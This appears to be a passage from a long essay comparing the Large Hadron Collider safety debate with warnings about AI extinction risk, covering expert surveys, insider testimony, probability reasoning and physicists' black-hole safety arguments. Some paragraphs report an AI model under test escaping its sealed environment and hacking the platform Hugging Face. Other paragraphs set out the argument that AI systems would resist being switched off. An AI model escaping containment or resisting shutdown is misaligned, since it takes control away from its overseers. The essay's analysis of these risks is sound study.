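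Johnson himself writes in the abstract of his 2021 article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, that "no credible source considers such a disaster likely." He proposes that judges who cannot settle the physics should examine the people who assessed the risk. They would look for conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and untested assumptions, and use these to estimate how likely the assessment was to be wrong. Judges could do much the same with AI companies' statements about their own products, whether reassuring or alarming.

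### People who took both alarms seriously

Some of the people who warn about AI had also thought about the LHC's safety, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether they worry about everything. Toby Ord, a philosopher, and Anders Sandberg, who studied global risks, both worked at Oxford. In 2008, they and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand used the LHC as the main example in a paper on what to do when a safety argument may be flawed. They argued that CERN's report should not settle the question, but did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten.

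A longer discussion took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. One of its main writers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to warn about AI. In September 2008, just after the accident with the magnets, he asked readers how many breakdowns in a row would make them suspect that a working LHC would destroy the world. Years later, when a newcomer asked whether the forum had really believed in the danger, another reader explained that the question was meant to help people work out how unlikely they thought the danger was, by imagining how much evidence would change their minds.

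Yudkowsky then noticed that his own views were inconsistent. He thought one in a million was too high an estimate of the danger, since he would much rather have run the LHC than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. But he doubted that he could make a million statements as confidently as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once.

His readers disagreed on the answer. One guessed one in a thousand, based on how often a small minority of scientists turns out to be right. Another objected that under this rule every minority theory would get one in a thousand, so a thousand and one rival theories of doom would have a combined probability above 1. A commenter addressed as Anders, almost certainly Sandberg, argued that people make mistakes so often that nobody should start below one in a thousand for any event, however unlikely it seems.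 But he added that evidence such as cosmic rays allows a much lower figure. A later commenter was prepared to make the million statements. Another thought that everyone privately put the danger above one in a million but that "no one would do anything to stop the thing from running".

This counts a little against their warnings about AI. One in a thousand was a poor estimate even in 2008, when the reviews by Giddings, Mangano and the safety group were public. The method behind it makes any imaginable catastrophe look fairly serious, because people are always fallible. An estimate of AI risk reached in the same way, from a general sense that experts may be wrong, should be discounted just as much.

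But the writers did not treat the two dangers alike. Yudkowsky thought one in a million was too high an estimate of the collider's risk, yet he is now among the most pessimistic people about AI. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who raised alarms about everything would not have separated the two cases so sharply. The participants mostly argued about how to reason with very small probabilities, and nobody in the exchange proposed joining Wagner's lawsuit. The sceptic's charge also doesn't apply to many of the people who matter most in the AI debate, such as Hinton and Bengio, who came to their views in a different way.

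### Insiders on both sides of the AI warning

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with a third computer scientist for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize the following year. According to Ball, he called Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has led an international scientific review of AI safety commissioned by governments. In 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

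At Anthropic, Hubinger studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He offered the estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, the 27-year-old whose resignation had started that month's argument. Coxon had earlier worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". He was in a good position to know the first claim, since he had worked among those people at two companies. The second is a judgement about the world, and his experience as an employee supports it much less.

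When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model under test escaped its sealed environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face. Ball objects that this required no inside knowledge, and that Ball could have made up the story himself. He is right that Coxon added nothing to the public facts of the incident, so a viewer who already knew about it should not have treated an insider's mention of it as further evidence.

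Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, rejects the warning. He led AI research at Meta for years and argues that today's language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He also denies that a more intelligent system would want to dominate people. The three men, who received the prize for the same body of work, are therefore split two to one, a larger division than Johnson could find in all of particle physics.

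Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, also dismisses the fear, but on narrower grounds. "We are very far away," he told Broad and Metz, adding that he would sooner worry about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. Someone could agree with him about the timing and about which danger is larger, and still think AI might become extremely dangerous later.

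Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, sees the Hugging Face incident as a sign of poor security at OpenAI, while Coxon sees it as a sign of what a future system might do. Mitchell points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both views can be true, because people who worry about control expect a model to use a route left open by mistake, and better security would have helped.

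### What AI researchers say in surveys

Famous researchers are a poor sample of the field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed ordinary researchers in late 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent. They asked different groups slightly different questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

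| What the question named as the cause | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from AI with superhuman abilities were more likely than bad ones. In a 2022 survey with 738 respondents, the medians for the first and last questions in the table were also 5 and 10 per cent.

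These figures are rough. An inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the answer to the last question should never be higher than the answer to the first. The median answer to the last question is twice as high, so the respondents were evidently not deriving their probabilities from a theory. The questions also combine extinction with a permanent loss of power, which people might survive, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey predates all the models and incidents that prompted the argument of September 2026, so it cannot show whether opinion has shifted since.

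Even with generous allowance for all this, AI researchers in 2023 saw the risks of their field very differently from how particle physicists saw theirs in 2008. If half or even three-quarters of the worried respondents were mistaken about their own opinions, a sizeable minority of the field would still give the danger a probability high enough to take seriously. However, the typical respondent thought a catastrophe unlikely, so the survey doesn't support the claim that experts expect one.

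Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of the disagreement, in a smaller study published in 2025. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some experts may therefore be dismissing an argument they have not met. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its risks, so the direction of cause is unclear.

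In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on political and economic questions. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. A sceptic might reasonably trust the superforecasters more because of their records, but when some of the tournament's shorter-term questions came due, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in 2025. These questions were about AI's abilities, so the results support the specialists more on how fast the technology will improve than on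 how dangerous it will be.

### Whether insiders are worth listening to

Ball's objection to insiders is that the industry has set the terms of the debate, though he thinks Coxon was truly worried and Hubinger was sincere. He describes Senator Bernie Sanders telling *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give these warnings. Ball answers that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness make cognitive scientists despair. He also cites an optimistic forecast by Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which drug developers find hard to believe.

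The examples support a narrower conclusion than Ball draws. Building AI systems does not make someone an expert on minds or medicine, but lacking that expertise does not make AI researchers worse judges of AI than people who have never worked on it. Their authority is limited to their own subject, however, and whether an AI catastrophe could happen depends on biology, computer security, military command and politics as well as on what AI systems will be able to do.

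Whether an LHC collision could make a black hole, whether the hole would evaporate, and how fast it would grow if it did not are all questions of physics. Particle physicists, astrophysicists and specialists in gravity could together assess every step of the argument. No profession can do that for AI risk. This weakens Hinton's authority when he warns of extinction, but it also weakens LeCun's and Etzioni's when they dismiss the risk.

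Another charge is hype. Ball suggests that alarm can become a kind of salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. This is a fair reason to be wary of company executives, who may gain if their technology seems powerful and dangerous, and of a firm like Anthropic that presents itself as the careful one. It doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left his job and accused two of the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. It also doesn't fit Hinton, who had left his job too, or Bengio, a university professor. Hubinger is a mixed case, because he was criticising the activity that funds his salary, but his work on AI safety would matter less if the danger were imaginary.

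Broad and Metz report a more serious objection, that belief in AI's dangers came before the evidence. They contrast an airline scientist, who estimates the risk of crashes from past crashes, with AI researchers who held their beliefs before the technology had shown much power. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when the fear of AI took hold in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He says too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says this framing predates the success of deep learning and has persisted since.

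This is true of Yudkowsky and many people who followed him, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. It is much less true of Hinton and Bengio, who both worked in the field for decades before sounding an alarm. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think AI was 30 to 50 years or more from surpassing people, but no longer thought so. Bengio has described a similar change of mind after ChatGPT appeared.

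Believing something early is also no fault in itself. Astronomers predicted the return of Halley's comet before anyone saw it come back. Early belief becomes a problem when believers would take any event as confirmation. If an AI system obeys its instructions, a believer may say it is hiding its aims, and if it disobeys, the believer may say the danger has arrived. Someone who reasons this way learns nothing from either event, and neither does anyone who relies on their testimony. So it is worth asking Hubinger or Coxon what they would have expected to see by now if they were wrong, and asking the other side the same question. Ellis described CERN's safety reviews as a foregone conclusion, and someone who would have called the LHC safe whatever the review found gives the public no information by calling it safe.

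### How much a warning should change an estimate

Whatever an insider's motives, the likelihood ratio measures what the warning is worth as evidence, just as it does for a public panic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that insiders are twice as likely to sound an alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. An alarm doubles the odds from 2:98 to 4:98, which raises the probability to about 3.9 per cent, so a catastrophe is still very unlikely. It would be a mistake to jump to near certainty because a researcher resigned, or to ignore the resignation without a reason to think the researcher would have resigned anyway.

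The ratio depends partly on what the witness knows. An insider who has seen unpublished test results is more likely to be alarmed if those results are alarming, so the ratio may be well above 2. If the insider knows only what the newspapers have printed, the warning adds almost nothing to their reports. Coxon's answer to CNN puts him closer to the second case, at least on the mechanism of extinction.

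A speaker's interests also affect how much a warning should count. If companies would talk about extinction just as readily without any danger, because it makes their products sound powerful, their warnings should leave the estimate at 2 per cent. People who lose money or work by speaking are less likely to do so without a reason, so a warning from a departing employee is stronger evidence than one in a chief executive's speech. By the same standard, a CERN physicist who called the LHC unsafe would have been a more convincing witness than Wagner, but none came forward.

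Several warnings are stronger evidence if the people giving them reached their views independently. Suppose five insiders each give a warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real. If each reached it separately, the odds of danger rise from 2:98 to 64:98, a probability of about 40 per cent. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the probability rises only to 3.9 per cent. Real cases lie somewhere in between. Many of the people who warn about AI have read the same books, attended the same meetings and worked at the same few companies, so a hundred signatures on a statement are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. The same reasoning applies to dismissals. A denial that is twice as likely if there is no danger would bring 3.9 per cent back down to 2. LeCun's disagreement with two close colleagues may count for more than that, because he had access to the same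 knowledge and came to the opposite view.

The endorsements of the LHC were not independent either, since most relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano. This mattered less because the paper set out its assumptions and calculations, which critics could check directly. Kent could find the mistake in the Brookhaven report, and Plaga could look for one in Giddings and Mangano. Critics have nothing comparable to check behind Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent. Ball says it seems to have come out of thin air, and that nobody who reported it appeared curious about how Hubinger had reached it.

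## How physicists put a limit on the collider risk

In the cosmic-ray argument, physicists count the natural collisions comparable to the LHC's and work out what they would have destroyed by now if they were dangerous. This does not rule out danger from black holes, because the products of natural collisions move at different speeds than the products of LHC collisions. Physicists therefore added several other arguments, which a few critics examined in detail.

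### Matching a collision with a cosmic ray

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier atomic nuclei that arrive from space at nearly the speed of light. When one hits a proton in the atmosphere, the target is practically at rest, so a much smaller share of the energy can go into making new particles than in an LHC collision, where both protons are moving. Momentum is conserved, so the debris must keep moving forward, and the energy in that motion cannot go into new particles. Two protons that meet head-on at the same speed have no overall momentum, so all of their energy is available.

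Physicists write s for the square of the available energy. If a particle with energy E and momentum p hits a stationary particle of the same mass m, then s = (E + m)² − p², with mass and momentum both expressed as energies. Since p² = E² − m², this simplifies to s = 2mE + 2m². The last term is negligible for a fast cosmic ray, so E = s/(2m). The LHC's design energy of 14 TeV gives s = 14² = 196 TeV², and a proton's mass is 0.000938 TeV, so a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of 196/0.001876, or roughly 100,000 TeV (10¹⁷ eV), to match it. That is about 7,500 times the energy of the LHC collision, but instruments have recorded cosmic rays of around 10²⁰ eV, a thousand times higher.

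CERN expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the collider's working life. Ellis and colleagues compared this with the number of collisions caused by cosmic rays. A cosmic ray of at least 10¹⁷ eV hits a given square centimetre of the Earth only about once in 600,000 years. But the Earth has 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres of surface and is 4.5 billion years old, so it has taken more than 3 × 10²² such hits, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger, so its total is equivalent to about a billion programmes. The visible universe has some 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, which brings the total to about 10³¹ programmes, with roughly 3 × 10¹³ more every second.

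These totals depend on what cosmic rays are made of. The 56 protons and neutrons in an iron nucleus share its energy, so the nucleus needs 56 times as much energy before any one of them can match an LHC proton. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) puts the Earth's total at about 10²² if all the cosmic rays are protons. If they were all iron, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁰, which is still nearly 2,000 times the total expected at an LHC detector.

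The number of cosmic-ray collisions is enough to rule out danger from vacuum decay. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would expand in the same way whatever started it, so if cosmic rays could start one, it would have consumed large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago. The number also rules out danger from magnetic monopoles, because the strong magnetic charge of any that cosmic rays produced would have stopped them inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived.

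Strangelets need more care, because they would come from collisions of heavy nuclei and the air consists mostly of light ones. The four physicists who reported to Brookhaven, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, instead used the Moon, which has no atmosphere and whose surface iron has been struck by iron nuclei from space for billions of years. They had to assume that collisions of iron resemble collisions of gold. They also had to make an assumption about the strangelets' speed, since a fast one might break up in the lunar rock before doing any harm. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed out possible flaws in this kind of evidence. He noted that the four had come to acknowledge that all of it would be invalid if strangelets had particular unfortunate properties, but added that the flaws did not affect the theoretical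 arguments against strangelets.

By 2008 Ellis and colleagues also had measurements from RHIC. The particles emerging from its collisions fit a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, whereas a strangelet would fall apart at tens of billions of degrees. They compared the chance of making a strangelet to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions are at least as hot and have a lower density of the protons and neutrons from which one could form. The LHC should therefore make strangelets less readily than RHIC, which had already been running for eight years.

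### Fast black holes and slow ones

Black holes are the hard case for the comparison with cosmic rays because of their speed. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, any particle it creates keeps much of its momentum. A 14 TeV black hole made this way would travel within one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. In the LHC, the momenta of the two protons cancel, so whatever they create can be much slower. Most black holes from the LHC would still escape the Earth, because the colliding quarks rarely carry equal shares of their protons' momentum. A few might be slower than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to leave the planet, and stay inside it.

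A black hole without electric charge would interact with matter only through gravity, and while it was so small it would collide with something only about once on its way through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano estimated that it would have to cross about three million kilometres of rock before it slowed down, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. The Sun would not stop it either. Neutral black holes from cosmic rays could therefore have been passing through the Earth since it formed without doing any damage, so the Earth's survival is not evidence that a slow one that stayed inside would be harmless.

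Giddings and Mangano asked what series of things would have to go wrong before a black hole from the LHC could harm the Earth.

### What would have to go wrong

A black hole made at the collider could be dangerous only if it failed to evaporate. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that Hawking's original derivation of evaporation contains apparently invalid steps, because it uses vibrations of much higher frequency than any established theory covers. Other physicists have since derived the same result without those steps. Even without Hawking's result, quantum mechanics gives a reason to expect decay, because a heavy particle decays into lighter ones unless some conserved quantity prevents it. No conserved quantity protects a black hole formed from two quarks, since ordinary particles can carry away everything it contains. It should decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, less time than light takes to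 cross a thousandth of the width of a proton.

Even if the black holes lasted, most would have an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do, and physicists know well how charged particles slow down in matter. The Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge if its mass was below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one with a mass well over 100 TeV. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have been collecting inside both for billions of years with no visible effect.

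A black hole could avoid this only by losing its charge. A very strong electric field can create pairs of charged particles out of empty space, a process called the Schwinger mechanism. The hole would absorb the particle of opposite charge while the other escaped. But the physics is nearly the same as that of Hawking radiation. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge and yet not evaporate, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They granted that present knowledge did not strictly exclude this possibility, and assumed it for the rest of their paper.

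A neutral, permanent black hole that was slow enough to stay inside the Earth would start out much smaller than an atom, and it could capture a nucleus only when its gravity overcame the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow into it like a fluid. Gravity returns to its ordinary strength beyond a crossover distance related to the size of the extra dimensions. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they have to be. The crossover is at around 20 nanometres with three extra dimensions and no larger than an atom with four or more. In the latter case, the black hole would do most of its growing under ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a small mass.

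Wherever Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. They used the fastest growth they could justify for a black hole inside the Earth, treating rock as a liquid that falls in without resistance. Because the survival of dense stars was their evidence against the danger, they used the slowest growth they could justify for a black hole inside one.

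| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| Two | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| Three | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| Four or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

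With three or more extra dimensions, the black hole would grow too slowly to endanger anyone in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. With four or more, it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after a hundred billion years, and its growth could release no more than a few hundred kilowatts. Giddings and Mangano called the growth times for one or two extra dimensions "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

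For those cases they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are so dense that the slowing distance drops from three million kilometres to about 1.5 kilometres, so they would catch the fast black holes that pass through the Earth. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, a white dwarf of the Sun's mass would catch more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. Any one of these should then destroy the star in the time shown in the table.

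Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are far older than that. Giddings and Mangano listed eight, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They needed stars heavy enough to stop the black holes, with magnetic fields too weak to drain the energy of incoming cosmic rays. They noted that another measurement gave one of the eight a lower mass, but the argument does not need all of them. They calculated that a black hole grows about 19,000 times faster in such a star than in the Earth. So if black holes have not destroyed a white dwarf in a billion years, they should not destroy the Earth for trillions.

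Neutron stars are even denser than white dwarfs and would stop a black hole in a fraction of a millimetre. Physicists can therefore use them to test the cases with four or more extra dimensions, in which the heaviest black holes could pass through a white dwarf. But neutron stars have very strong magnetic fields, which drain the energy of incoming protons. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays would hit the companion star, and any neutral black holes they produced would fly on into the neutron star, unaffected by its field. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from white dwarfs, because it could fail if the most energetic cosmic rays are nearly all heavy nuclei. But with four or more extra dimensions, the Earth would be safe anyway.

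According to the growth calculation, the Earth is safe if gravity returns to normal within about 20 nanometres. The evidence from stars rules out dangerous black holes if gravity returns to normal only beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap by more than a factor of ten, so a moderate error in either limit would not leave a gap between them.

The argument does not automatically extend to stronger machines. By the formula above, a 100 TeV collider matches cosmic rays of about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV, which are some 2,600 times rarer than those that match the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They ruled out stable charged black holes but had to recalculate production, capture and growth for neutral ones.

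### Plaga's objection

Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, accepted these calculations but questioned whether they covered every kind of black hole. He used a model by the physicists Casadio and Harms, in which a small black hole radiates much more weakly than Hawking predicted and so lives longer. Its radiation becomes stronger as it takes in matter, until the radiation pressure prevents further growth. In Plaga's example this happens within a few milliseconds, when the hole has a mass of about a kilogram. From then on it converts everything it takes in to radiation and emits 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a roughly 12-megaton bomb exploding every second, for much longer than the Sun will last.

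The same black hole inside a white dwarf would be about ten thousand times fainter than the star and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume it. Astronomers would see an ordinary old star, so the survival of such stars would not be evidence against the danger.

Three theorists at CERN had anticipated this kind of loophole nine years earlier. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* they imagined strangelets that could grow only to about the mass of the Earth, and so would destroy the planet but leave every star looking normal. They wrote that an "ad hoc" hypothesis can always defeat safety arguments based on observations of stars. Their answer was that nature is unlikely to be so finely tuned. Plaga insisted that his scenario was not ad hoc, because the model came from the published literature.

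In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) focused on Plaga's figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. They pointed out that the power of Hawking radiation depends on the radius of the black hole. For the radius in Plaga's example, 10⁻⁷ metres, the standard formula gives a tenth of a microwatt, less than his figure by a factor of 10²³. They traced the difference to a formula he had written in terms of mass, which works only if mass and radius have their ordinary relationship. By that relationship, a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. Plaga's figure therefore contradicted his own assumption that the black hole radiates less than Hawking predicted.

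In a revised version, Plaga replied that he had followed Casadio and Harms and had not used the standard formula in the way his critics supposed. This does not fully answer the objection, because he set the scale of the Casadio and Harms formula by matching it to the standard one in a range where he said it was unclear whether the standard one applied. The huge power output depends on that step.

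In 2009, Casadio, Harms and a colleague used the same model as Plaga to argue against catastrophic black-hole growth. Plaga replied that they had capped one free parameter at 10,000 kilograms without giving a reason, although experiments allowed higher values at which growth would run away. If he described their paper correctly, his objection was fair, but it shows only that the model permits a disaster for some values of a parameter that nobody has measured.

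Plaga's other objection is simpler, and Giddings and Mangano did not answer it. Their calculation of how white dwarfs stop black holes assumes that each hole has at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Nobody can reliably calculate how lighter ones behave. Plaga suggested that these might interact more weakly than expected and pass through white dwarfs as they pass through ordinary stars. With two extra dimensions, he suggested, a tenfold reduction in interaction strength would be more than enough. This leaves a gap in the evidence from stars, but it does not affect the general quantum argument that black holes made from quarks should decay back into ordinary particles. A disaster would still require that argument to be wrong.

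He also proposed precautions beyond raising the energy in steps. CERN planned to record and analyse only about one collision in ten million, and he wanted it to examine more whenever the machine was running. He wanted the detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole immediately so that operators could stop the beam.

### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

The LHC's defenders had a much stronger case than Brookhaven had in 1999. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, four physicists called the possible mechanisms of catastrophe "firmly excluded" by arguments from well-established laws, but their reassurance about black holes in future colliders no longer held after the 2001 papers on extra dimensions. To their credit, they had also written that physicists should reconsider black holes whenever a new machine reached higher energies. The 2008 analysis assumes that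 extra dimensions exist and works out the consequences.

It might still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this possibility in a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). To get P(X), the overall probability of disaster, readers also have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely a disaster would be in that case.

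Suppose a report's argument rules out a disaster if it is sound, so that P(X|A) = 0, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it is. The first half of the formula is then zero, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. An estimate of one in a trillion instead of zero would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues used a more worrying example, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 for both the flaw and the disaster given a flaw. The total risk is then about one in a million, even if the report's own estimate is one in a billion.

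"Probing the Improbable" gives reasons for taking seriously a 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed. It estimates from journal retraction rates that at least 1 in 1,000 scientific papers contain a major error. An argument can also fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory or in the arithmetic, and a longer argument has more places for a mistake. In a 1999 paper on strangelets, three theorists at CERN concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of RHIC operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere.

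Ord and colleagues could also point to an actual flaw in a safety case. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to consider the evidence if the Earth had been destroyed. RHIC had by then run for five years on a safety case that ignored this. After correcting for it using the ages of planets, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

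The formula needs a value for P(X|not A), and here the paper is less persuasive. If an engineer certifies a bridge with a wrong calculation, the mistake does not make the bridge weaker. Discovering it only removes one reason for confidence, and the probability should return to whatever the remaining evidence supports. After the 2001 papers removed the old reassurance about black holes, later work found other reasons for thinking the LHC safe. Correcting the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom found did not reveal a danger either.

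Some flaws do hide a danger. Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. But a hydrogen bomb that works is certain to explode, and a mistake in the model only changes the size of the explosion. A mistake in the collider calculation would be dangerous only if the laws of physics also allowed the collider to make black holes that don't decay.

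Ord and colleagues needed P(X|not A) to be below 0.15 per cent for the LHC to be acceptable under their example limit on expected deaths, and they thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The list of things that would have to go wrong supplies much of that argument, even if all the evidence from stars is worthless. Some invented numbers illustrate this. There might be a 1 in 10 chance that extra dimensions have the right size, 1 in 1,000 that black holes fail to decay, 1 in 10 that they still lose their charge, and 1 in 10 that the LHC makes one slow enough to stay in the Earth. Together these multiply to one in a million, the figure in the first example above. Someone who doubts quantum mechanics more than this would get a larger number, and nobody can calculate the right one. The method shows that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee was wrong to speak of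 "proof", though not that the LHC was dangerous.

Under the formula, a safety case is also stronger if it has several independent parts, since a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this. The parts were not fully independent, because the same two people wrote all of them. Ord and colleagues recommended that other groups repeat such calculations, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team assesses it objectively. Plaga did part of the red team's work on his own initiative.

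Some people objected that the reasoning proves too much, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so as dropping it. The collider lies between the pencil and the bomb. Physicists had published theories in which it would make black holes, and Plaga found a model in which these black holes might last long enough to do harm, but only by choosing favourable values for unmeasured quantities.

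## What follows from having no such limit for AI

The physicists' limit on the collider risk had gaps, but critics could check it. Physicists could set that limit because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, and because theory described how a black hole would behave once it formed. Nobody has a comparable limit for advanced AI, and people can easily overinterpret its absence as a sign of either danger or safety.

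### What a limit would need

Researchers would need either a natural record or a settled theory to bound the risk from AI in the same way. The record would have to cover many past cases in which a species built machines more capable than itself, and show how many of those species survived. The theory would have to predict, from a description of an AI system and its training, what the system would do in untested situations.

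A disaster's risk can be estimated even if that exact disaster has never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid large enough to wreck civilisation hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often larger ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin world agriculture.

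Researchers cannot do this for AI. Small incidents have occurred, but nobody knows how their frequency relates to that of large ones. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor review the reference classes that forecasters have tried, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

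Theory does not make up for the lack of such a limit. An AI model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody has a theory that reliably predicts what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The mistake is easy to explain afterwards, but developers cannot fully predict such errors from the training.

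The main theoretical argument for danger, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want. A system with a badly specified goal would still have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, so it would resist correction, and it would succeed if it had improved itself far beyond human ability. Each step may be plausible, but none comes with a rate or a probability, whereas Giddings and Mangano could estimate how many years a black hole would take to consume a star.

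### What stands in its place

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its contributors include Hinton and Russell, who warn of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the forecasts. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. This would require systems that have sufficient abilities, tend to use them against their overseers, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

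Bengio and colleagues are fairly reassuring about present systems. They found early signs, mostly in laboratories, of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at the necessary level. They say there isn't enough evidence to determine whether or how today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to that risk in future systems. They call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench useless measures and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Their assessment of present systems dates from February 2026, before that summer's incidents. According to the report, the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

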